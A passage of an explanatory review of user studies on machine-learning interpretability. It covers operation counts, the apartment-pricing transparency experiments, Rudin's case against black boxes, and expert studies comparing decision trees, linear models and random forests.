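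Lage and colleagues also wrote the rules themselves instead of using a learning algorithm. They wrote one set for each combination of settings and shuffled its terms between tasks, so quirks of a particular set could explain some of the differences between conditions. They made the rules about aliens so that participants couldn't use common sense, but this means the experiments can't detect the benefit that students may have got from larger models of familiar labor agreements.

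### Counting the operations behind one prediction

Rule sets have lines and chunks to count, but linear formulas don't. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that would work for any kind of model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, they proposed counting the operations a computer performs to get from one input to its output, as a stand-in for the work a person would have to do.

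The loan score, 2 × income − 3 × missed payments with a threshold of 4, takes four operations (two multiplications, one subtraction and one comparison). A score with eight features would take sixteen (eight multiplications, seven additions or subtractions and one comparison). A formula takes the same number of operations for every applicant, while the number for a tree depends on the applicant's path. Because operations can be counted for each prediction, their number matches the textbook claim better than the number of leaves or coefficients does.

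Slack and colleagues counted operations by running code, so their counts include some bookkeeping that a person would hardly notice. For a decision tree, the program performs three operations per question (looking up a value, checking whether it has reached an endpoint, and choosing a branch) and two more at the endpoint. An answer reached after five questions takes 17 operations, and one reached after ten takes 32.

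The experiment compared decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. Logistic regression starts with a weighted sum, like the loan score, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here e is about 2.7. The model gives a "yes" if the output is at least 0.5. If the lender used the score minus 4 as the total, an applicant with a score of 7 would have a total of 3 and an output of about 0.95. A score of 1 would give a total of −3 and an output of about 0.05.

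Participants saw each tree as a diagram. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum. For the network, they filled in a similar worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. The paper reproduces a worksheet for a network with two input features, which contains 18 multiplications, compared with two for logistic regression on the same number of features.

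The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features and no real-world meaning. They had also planned to use ten features but dropped this after a pilot study took too long. They rotated most of the data, which probably made it harder for the trees to fit. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary through a series of tests. One tree in the paper uses only two features but takes ten tests to reach one of its answers.

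A thousand people took part through Prolific, another online platform, and each worked with one model of each kind. They calculated the output for one input, then gave the new output after one feature changed slightly. This "what if" question is a counterfactual simulation, and people could still see the model while answering it. For the two arithmetic models, they could also see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Half of the right answers were "yes", and the small change altered the output in half of the cases, so guessing or repeating the first answer would succeed no more than half of the time.

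Slack and colleagues analyzed the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and confirmed that they had really tried.

| Model | Forward simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees did significantly better than the other two models on both questions. Logistic regression beat the network on the "what if" question, but its small lead in forward simulation could have been chance. People could follow the network's worksheet to the correct output somewhat more often than chance without understanding the model, since their "what if" answers about the effect of a small change were no better than guessing.

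These results agree with the usual ranking of the three models, but the scores for the supposedly interpretable ones are not high. Logistic regression is a standard example of an interpretable model, yet more than a third of people got a yes-or-no question wrong with every step laid out. Many of the steps involved negative numbers and decimals, such as −218 × 0.2, and a single mistake with a minus sign can reverse the result. The worksheet also had people calculate a final fraction that they didn't need. The output reaches 0.5 exactly when the total reaches zero, so the sign of the total is enough to answer the question. An operation count measures the work in one way of computing the output, and there may be a shorter way.

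### How far the count predicts difficulty

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues note that people also took longer on the "what if" question, most clearly for trees. This second increase is more informative than the first because the worksheets did not lead people through the calculation again.

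People still answered the "what if" question much faster than the first one. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of running the whole model again. That is plausible for trees, where someone can see whether the new value sends the case down a different branch. It is doubtful for networks, since people who answer quickly and do no better than chance may be guessing.

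Slack and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy falls as operations increase, but they found a clear trend only within decision trees. They found none within logistic regression or the networks, perhaps because the operation counts for those models covered a narrower range. The counts for logistic regression and the networks also didn't overlap, so people may have done worse on networks because of the extra operations or because of something else about networks. The researchers suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only networks needed that many, so the study doesn't show whether a tree or a logistic regression of the same size would be equally hard.

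Despite these gaps, the results for aliens and for worksheets are consistent. When a prediction takes more steps to work out, people take longer and sometimes make more mistakes. This supports the textbook claim when "more interpretable" means that a person has less to do for each prediction. It gives less support to size as a general standard of interpretability.

The steps also differ in difficulty, as the new concepts in the alien rules showed. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* puts numbers on this for arithmetic. The researchers collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to questions about the outputs and behavior of mathematical formulas. They combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence to get a score out of 100, and fitted an equation to predict it:

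score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Without its threshold, the loan score has a size of 7 and three operations, so the equation gives it 76.2. Adding a constant to the formula would lower the result by 0.9. Taking the square root of income would lower it by 4.1, and taking the square root again would lower it by another 8.6. A plain operation count treats each of these changes as one extra step. The equation is only a rough guide, because it explains about half of the variation in the scores and many of the respondents came from universities or an online mathematics forum.

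The best measure of complexity may also vary from one problem to another. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and other researchers had an algorithm search for models that were both accurate and easy to use, guided by people's results with the models rather than by a fixed measure. Those results tended to favor different measures of complexity on different datasets.

### Predicting without calculating

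The number of operations matters only if people have to carry them out. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a ranked feed but no description of the algorithm. They practiced with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some algorithms only counted something, such as likes or first-person pronouns. Others used a large language model to rate how well a post was written or how factual it seemed.

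An algorithm's complexity was a poor guide to how well participants could predict its output. They predicted the language model's ratings of writing quality and factual tone about 80% of the time or better, although no one could perform the billions of operations behind those ratings. They did only a little better than chance when the algorithm counted pronouns or commas. Popowski and colleagues argue that an algorithm is predictable if it meets three conditions: its concept comes to mind easily, people can grasp the concept as a single idea, and they apply it in the same way as the algorithm. Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest.

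The second condition draws on chunking, as the alien experiments did. Likes, views and retweets are three features, but people who use social media can treat them as one idea, engagement. The new concepts in the alien experiments were unfamiliar and slowed people down, so a concept seems to save readers work only when they already know it.

Operation counts can still be useful for transparent models. People failed to predict the pronoun counter because they didn't guess what it was counting, and anyone who had seen the rule could have applied it. Participants who described their algorithm's rule completely correctly were right 97.5% of the time. But some people predicted well without finding the rule. About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. For example, many who saw posts ranked only by likes thought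 that replies, views or retweets mattered too. Popular posts tend to have many of each, so the mistake rarely led to a wrong prediction.

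## Showing people a simple or a complex price model

The people who filled in worksheets saw the whole model, while those who predicted social media feeds saw none of it. To find out what seeing a model adds, researchers have to give two groups the same predictions and show only one group the model behind them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and also varied the size of the model. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment. They wanted to know whether people could predict the model's output, followed it when that would help them, and noticed when it was badly wrong.

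### The same predictions, presented in four ways

Participants priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a model. The researchers took apartments that had sold between 2013 and 2015 and described each one by eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, maintenance fee, days on the market, distance from the subway and distance from a school. The smaller of their two models used only the two most predictive features:

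price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The apartment actually sold for $925,000.

The larger model used all eight features. Each model was either visible, with its coefficients on the screen and a plain-English explanation beforehand, or hidden, with arrows leading from the features into a box labeled "model". This 2 × 2 design has two factors (size and visibility) with two settings each, so researchers can measure the effect of each factor and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the four groups, and in the first two experiments a fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

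Two models fitted in the usual way would often give different predictions for the same apartment. If people then followed the eight-feature model more closely, they might be responding to its better predictions rather than to its presentation. To rule this out, the researchers gave both models the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, then fitted the larger model's other six coefficients with those values held fixed. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers also rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception described below, used only apartments whose two rounded predictions matched. All four groups therefore saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any systematic difference in their behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

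The hidden eight-feature model was a simple formula, but participants couldn't have known that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors meant it to represent any model whose workings users can't see, such as a neural network.

Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two. People in the two-feature groups had information that their model didn't use, as users of simple models often do. For example, a judge who gets a risk score based on a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court also hears the defendant speak. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that accurately predicts how often people go to the movies. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person.

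### Measuring simulation and deviation

Participants first practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and then learned the real price. They went on to twelve new apartments without feedback. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price.

If m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the person's guess at that prediction, and uₐ is the person's own estimate of the selling price, the two main measures are:

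simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000 for an apartment. Someone who expected it to predict $900,000 has a simulation error of $100,000. If the same person then estimates that the apartment sold for $950,000, their deviation is $50,000.

Lower simulation error means better forward simulation. Deviation measures how closely people follow the model, and whether they should follow it depends on the apartment. The first ten test apartments were ordinary, and the model generally priced them more accurately than people did. The last two were unusual, and the model greatly overpriced them, so a large downward deviation on these meant that someone had corrected its mistake.

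### Better predictions of the output, but no closer following

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
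| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People were best at simulating the visible two-feature model, as the researchers had predicted. The probability of a difference at least this large if presentation had no effect (the p-value) was below 0.001. This clearly supports the textbook claim, at least when "more interpretable" means both small and visible and "easier to comprehend" means easier to predict.

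Showing people the model's coefficients reduced their average error in predicting its output by $74,000 when the model had two features, but increased it by $22,000 when the model had eight. People who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients had the largest average error of any group. A lender who publishes a long formula to help applicants predict its decisions could therefore leave them no better off.

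The longer calculation probably explains some of this, since participants had no worksheet to guide them through it. People with a hidden model couldn't attempt the calculation, but they had seen ten of its predictions during practice and could estimate from those.

Even the best group's average error was more than $100,000. The researchers had rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000, so anyone who worked out the two-feature formula exactly would have been within $50,000 of the answer. Many people must therefore have estimated or made mistakes. They had little reason to be careful, since everyone earned $2.50 regardless of accuracy.

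The experiment didn't support the second hypothesis, that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. On average, people deviated from the two-feature model's predictions by $155,000 and from the eight-feature model's by $151,000, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a much smaller one, but the small difference they found was in the opposite direction from the one they predicted.

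People would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. Based on the prices listed in the paper's appendix, the two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000. Participants with a model were off by over $230,000, because they adjusted its predictions and on average made them worse. They were still much more accurate than people without a model, and their accuracy was about the same for all four presentations.

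People's reported confidence in the model did not match how they used it. On a five-point scale, those with the visible two-feature model reported 0.25 points more confidence in its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model. A researcher who had asked only about confidence might have concluded that people would rely more on the simple visible model.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested in a different setting whether people would use a model more if they could see how it worked. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bike rentals from features such as the temperature and the time of day, and could earn up to £5 extra for accuracy. The model was a generalized additive model, which works out a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Only some participants saw the curves.

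In two of the three versions of the task, participants decided before they started whether to use the model. Those who saw the curves chose it slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes did significantly increase its use. Only 180 participants faced the choice, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of seeing the curves. Still, two research groups using different tasks and kinds of model found no clear evidence that seeing how a model works makes people rely on it more.

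### The apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people would notice a serious mistake, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives it

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000,

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, an apartment of the same size would come out at $816,000. The formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms even though they leave less space for everything else. Neither model takes account of how many bathrooms there are for each bedroom, and the eight-feature model's prediction also rounded to $1.5 million.

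People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistaken price less than people with a hidden model did (p = 0.003), even though their screens showed the $350,000 for each bathroom and the apartment had three bathrooms. The researchers had expected them to be better at catching the mistake.

Some participants may have relied on the model because they didn't know what apartments cost in New York. The second experiment therefore repeated the procedure with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical US levels. The results were almost the same. People were again best at simulating the visible two-feature model and worst at simulating the visible eight-feature one. They followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.626), and people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom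 apartment less (p < 0.001).

| Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | New York prices | Typical US prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $1.25 million | $122,000 |
| The model's own prediction | $1.5 million | $150,000 |

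In the second experiment, people were not significantly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, so the difference in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

The three-bathroom apartment never existed, so it has no real price to compare the estimates with. The other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million, which was 83% too high, and the eight-feature model predicted $1.10 million. This was the only apartment for which the models' rounded predictions differed.

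People's deviations from these predictions did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment, but people who saw the model's coefficients gave estimates further from this apartment's real price than people who used the model without seeing them (p < 0.001). People who had no model gave the most accurate estimates.

### When people guessed first

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of how far people follow a model. Someone may end up close to the model's prediction because they changed their mind after seeing it, or because they had the same price in mind all along. For the third experiment, the researchers used a measure from studies of how people take advice:

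weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before they see the model's prediction and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. The weight of advice is 0 if the person keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the prediction. For example, someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $950,000 has moved $150,000 out of a possible $200,000, so their weight of advice is 0.75. Someone who moves from $940,000 to $950,000 has the same deviation of $50,000, but their weight of advice is 10,000 / 60,000, or about 0.17.

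A small pilot study revealed a problem with this plan. Participants gave a first estimate for an apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. People who could see the two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet, which made those estimates less independent of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the formula's values for a bathroom and a square foot and were using them to price new apartments. That would be a sign of global understanding, which people with a small visible model seem to pick up without trying.

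In the experiment itself, 1,000 new people therefore priced all twelve apartments before hearing anything about a model, then priced them again with the model's predictions. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, and the difference was again not significant (p = 0.205). An extra group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely, averaging 0.61.

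These planned comparisons involve only two of the four groups. The appendix also compares both visible models with both hidden ones. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients followed the model slightly less closely on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, they gave its advice slightly more weight (p = 0.001). Seeing a model's coefficients may therefore affect how closely people follow it, but the effect is small and seems to depend on the procedure.

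More surprisingly, the difference in correcting mistakes disappeared in the third experiment. People who saw the coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model's price for either unusual apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors offer two possible reasons. One is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who could see the two-feature model had guessed most accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they were looking at a number that was much too high. People with a hidden model apparently assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. Their guesses were wrong about the model but gave them a more sensible anchor. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own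 first estimate of the price instead.

The other reason is information overload. People who could see the model may have had so many numbers in front of them that they overlooked the three bathrooms. The researchers mean overload of visual attention, which is different from the strain on working memory that may have slowed people down when the alien rules included new concepts. In the third experiment, participants looked at each apartment before any coefficients appeared, which gave them a chance to notice what was strange about it.

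### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation with 800 new people. They didn't have to guess the model's predictions, so they had no guess to anchor on. All of them were given the two-feature model, either visible or hidden. For unusual apartments, half also got a message warning them about the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Besides the 726-square-foot apartment, the researchers included an invented one with the same rooms in 350 square feet.

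| Apartment | Warning | Model's prediction | Average estimate, visible model | Average estimate, hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

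Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. This held for both apartments (p < 0.001). With the warning, both groups gave lower estimates and no longer differed significantly.

With the warning, the $110,000 gap for the 726-square-foot apartment disappeared. For the smaller apartment, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000. The remaining gap could be chance (p = 0.101) or a real difference that the warning reduced but didn't eliminate. The registered hypotheses covered the gap with and without the warning, but not the change between the two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can test that change directly.

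### Was it information overload?

Several of the results fit the overload explanation. The gap appeared in the fourth experiment even though nobody had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole cause. Pointing out the three bathrooms helped, as it should if people had missed them. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight coefficients had the most information on their screens, and on the ordinary apartments they simulated the model least accurately, followed it least and made the largest pricing errors. The difference in pricing errors was small, though, at most $16,000 in the first experiment, or roughly 1% of the average price.

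Other results fit less well with the idea that a crowded screen keeps people from noticing an unusual apartment. If it does, people should be less likely to notice one with eight coefficients on the screen than with two. But in both experiments that compared them this way, the average estimate was closest to the model's inflated price among people who saw two coefficients. These people were also the best at guessing the model's prediction, so they may have anchored on their guesses. The fourth experiment removed that anchor but used only the two-feature model, so it doesn't show whether additional coefficients make people overlook more.

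The warning might also close the gap even if overload had not caused it. Along with a note about the unusual combination of rooms, it included a request to consider that combination when making predictions. Someone who had noticed all three bathrooms but trusted the model could have read this as advice to lower the price.

The pilot study suggests a different cause. People with the visible two-feature model seemed to adopt its values as their own. Someone who believes a bathroom is worth $350,000 may see a home with three and think $1.5 million is reasonable. This would explain why the short formula, which is easier to learn, did more harm than the long one. It would also explain why there was no gap in the third experiment, where people had settled on their own prices before they saw any formula.

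The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers recorded people's estimates and confidence, but not where people looked or how they reasoned. The researchers suggest interviews or think-aloud studies to fill this gap, and they describe overload only as the apparent cause.

The practical advice doesn't depend entirely on which explanation is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software should warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them. The fourth experiment directly supports the warning. The third gives some support for asking for an estimate first, but it differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, such as a shorter practice phase. None of the four experiments tested showing the internals only on request.

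### Knowing how a price arises and knowing that it is wrong

Participants in these experiments didn't have to explain why the model predicted a particular price. Simulation error is the closest measure of whether they could, because a person who can predict the two-feature model's output probably has some idea of how bathrooms and floor area affect it. By that measure, the textbook claim holds for the small visible model but not for the large one.

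The poor performance on the unusual apartments is harder to interpret. A person can trace $1.5 million to three bathrooms at $350,000 each and still think the apartment is worth that much. To see the mistake, they also need to know something about apartments and apply it at the right moment. People who left the price too high may therefore have understood the prediction. But the experiments do contradict the expectation that people who can see how a model works will be better at catching its mistakes.

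It is unclear how far the results extend beyond this task. The participants were members of the public, and experienced property valuers might have rejected the three-bathroom price at once. All the models were linear, and all the apartments came from one neighborhood or a version of it with lower prices. The first three experiments included only two unusual apartments and the fourth added one more, and the model overpriced all of them because of the same bathroom coefficient. Participants who could see the model might have been more suspicious of it if its error had looked odd on the screen, such as a lower price for extra floor area.

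The eight-feature model had one coefficient of that sort, which subtracted money for each additional room to compensate for the overlap between total rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers note that people may have found this confusing or taken it for an error, and followed the model less closely as a result. If so, this coefficient, rather than the formula's length, caused some of the difference between the two-feature and eight-feature models. People with the two-feature model may have worried that it ignored six facts they could see. Nobody told them that including those facts would hardly have made the model more accurate.

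The researchers used the visible coefficients to work out that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price one apartment after another, the researchers were looking for a fault.

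## Interpretable models against black boxes in schools and housing

The apartment experiments used a hidden formula with eight features in place of a black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) used a real black box, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It tested whether people who work in schools and in property understood the forest less well than a single tree or a linear regression. The answer matters to a long-running dispute over which kind of model should guide decisions such as parole, medical care and school support.

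### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues against the common compromise of keeping a black box for its accuracy and adding a second model to explain its predictions. If the second model reproduced the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

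An explanation can also match a model's output but give the wrong reason for it, like the observer who forecast the lender's decisions well by assuming that it turned down renters. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both features are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly accurately using race. The explanation given to defendants would then be their race, which the original model did not use.

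Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of another arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see how it works may not realize this. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

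### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

People who defend black boxes usually reply that interpretable models make worse predictions. DARPA, the US defense research agency, published a well-known chart that places types of model along a smooth curve, from accurate but hard to explain to inaccurate but easy to explain. Rudin points out that the curve isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

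Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When data are well prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as income and missed payments, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

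Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes, although a single example can't refute the claim that this trade-off is avoidable in most cases. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model, like the one that forecast bike rentals. Given one random case of each class, the black box ranked the pair correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0%. Whether such a gap justifies a black box depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be.

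Both sides assume that people understand some types of model better than others. DARPA's curve ranks types of model by how explainable they are. Rudin recommends models with few parts because people can hold only about seven items in working memory. But that limit doesn't show that people understand predictions from a short list of rules better than predictions from a black box.

### Two studies with people who know the subject

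In the education study, the models predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school, so that the school could offer tutoring. In the housing study, they predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that officials could decide which homes tax assessors should inspect. Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people for each study. The education participants worked in US primary or secondary education, and the housing participants worked in property rental and leasing.

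Everyone read an overview of the model that showed how important each feature was to it as a whole. What else they saw depended on the model:

- Decision tree: a diagram of the tree.
- Linear regression: the formula and the cut-off for a "yes".
- Random forest with SHAP: diagrams of how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. SHAP is a popular method for estimating Shapley values.
- Random forest without SHAP: nothing more.

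Each person worked with one interpretable model and one version of the forest, in random order. For each model, they first predicted the model's output from the profile of one student or house. Then they saw another profile with the model's output and had to name the feature most important to the model overall. Finally, they rated eight statements on a five-point scale, five about how well they understood the system and three about how confusing it was.

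The models' results gave little support to the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In both studies, the most accurate black box got 89% of cases right and the most accurate interpretable model 88%. Bell and co-authors also measured precision among the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, because schools and assessors can handle only a limited number. On that measure, the best black box for housing led by 85% to 78%, but participants never saw that model. They worked with a random forest that scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

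### No significant difference between the classes

People's performance in forward simulation did not differ significantly between interpretable models and the forest. The reported p-value (0.296) and test statistic are identical for both studies, which could be a copying error.

Individual models did differ. In the education study, people predicted the output best with the forest without SHAP, although no model differed significantly from the tree. In the housing study, they did best with the forest with SHAP. According to the statistics in the paper's appendix, they did significantly worse in the housing study with the forest without SHAP (p < 0.001) and the linear regression (p = 0.002) than with the tree. Averaging the two versions of the forest hides the difference between the tree and the forest without SHAP, which is the closest the studies come to comparing a readable tree with an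 unexplained black box.

The other measures also vary within each class. These are the education results, with the percentages worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | People | Named the most important feature | Found the system confusing (average rating of 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83 | 78% | 27% |
| Linear regression | 77 | 94% | 53% |
| Random forest without SHAP | 69 | 87% | 20% |
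| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 96% | 38% |

People rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing than the forest in both studies (p = 0.004 for education and p < 0.001 for housing). In the education study, this was mainly because of the linear formula, which confused more than half of the people who saw it. The tree confused fewer people than the forest with SHAP did. Although the formula confused many people, 94% of those who saw it named the right feature, so a display can confuse people and still give them the answer they need.

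In the housing study, people also felt they understood the interpretable models less well than the black boxes (p = 0.014). Bell and co-authors write in their discussion that the two classes of model did not differ on any of the four measures, but their figures contradict this for the ratings.

They suggest that the extra material about interpretable models caused information overload. In the education study, people who reported confusion did worse at forward simulation, except with the forest without SHAP, an exception based on only 14 people. This is consistent with overload, but people who struggled with the question for other reasons might also have called the system confusing.

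### Naming the root of the tree

People were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the decision tree. Bell and colleagues found that they tended to pick the feature at the tree's root, where the first question is, or one at the end of a branch, even though the overview showed how important each feature was.

In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula and 75 of the 88 with SHAP named the house's grade, a quality rating. Of the 76 people with the tree, 30 named the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 its grade.

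A feature that appears in several questions further down a tree can do more in total to separate the two classes than the feature at the root. Someone can therefore follow the tree correctly from top to bottom and still misjudge which feature matters most. The root is a natural choice because every case passes through it. Piltaver and colleagues' participants classified animals almost perfectly, but they never had to make that kind of judgment.

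The wording of the question may also have misled people. They saw one student or house and the model's output for it, but had to name the feature that mattered most across all cases. Bell and co-authors acknowledge that some people answered for the case they were shown. For a single case, the last question on the path through a decision tree can be a sensible answer, since it may have determined the prediction. The guarantor question does this for some applicants in the second lender's tree.

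People with SHAP could misread the question in the same way and still answer correctly, because the top feature in a SHAP diagram was almost always the most important one overall. This coincidence may explain some of SHAP's lead over the tree.

### How black was the black box?

Even without SHAP, people who used the random forest knew its purpose and its features, and the question screens shaded the more important features darker. They only had to find the darkest row to name the most important feature, so a correct answer doesn't show that they understood how the forest arrived at its output.

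Forward simulation questions were harder to answer from the display alone, but people could use common sense. Teachers who know that first-year grades matter most will probably predict a pass for a student with good ones. Always predicting a pass would match the real outcomes of 77% of the students. No group saw only the profiles, so the studies can't show how much the displays added to what people would have guessed anyway. Each study also used just four profiles, so an unusually easy or difficult one could affect the results.

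This helps reconcile the findings with those of Slack and colleagues. Their participants did better with trees, but had to work through the neural networks by hand, using features with no real-world meaning. In Bell and co-authors' studies, participants knew what the features meant and didn't have to calculate anything for the forest. People can find a black box easier than a transparent model when the black box takes less work to use.

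The weak results for linear regression need a similar explanation. Bell and co-authors suggest that the formula describes the whole model, while forward simulation is about one case. But a formula with a cut-off contains everything needed to work out any case exactly, as the first lender's score does. People may not have done the arithmetic. They spent about nine minutes on average on the education survey and ten on the housing one, and in that time they had to get through two models, four questions and sixteen ratings.

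The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people understand interpretable and black-box models equally well. In the education study, people named the right feature 92% of the time for the black-box forest and 86% for the interpretable models (p = 0.087). The six-point gap might be chance or a real advantage for the black box. Each person gave only one right-or-wrong answer per task for each class of model, so the studies could easily miss differences of this size. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

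The studies do undermine the assumption that a model's type is enough to tell you how well people will do with it. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, as most people do with a television. That fairly describes forward simulation, but the textbook claim is about understanding why a model made a prediction, which neither task measured directly. The results also don't address Rudin's other arguments. An auditor can check a three-rule list for mistakes even if an official finds it no easier to predict than a black box.

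### Rating explanations instead of using them

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tested the trade-off curve between explainability and accuracy by asking people for their opinions. They combined earlier versions of the curve into one ranking, from most to least explainable: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines (which draw a boundary between two classes), ensembles such as random forests, and deep neural networks. The assumed ranking by accuracy is the reverse.

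The researchers trained all five on two medical problems, detecting heart disease from 13 features of 303 patients and detecting brain tumors in about 3,800 scans. Medical students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how good the kind of explanation each algorithm naturally produces was, such as a tree diagram or a set of weights. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 100 people for the heart problem and 101 for the scans. They didn't tell the participants how accurate the models were.

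| Algorithm | Median rating, heart | Median rating, brain | Accuracy, heart | Accuracy, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 74% | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 | 78% | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63% | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 | 84% | 89% |

The ratings fell into three groups instead of along a smooth curve. Students gave high ratings to the two tree-based algorithms, middling ratings to the two weight-based ones, and low ratings to the neural network. Linear regression, which should have come first, was in the middle group. Wanner and co-authors had found a similar pattern in an earlier survey in other fields.

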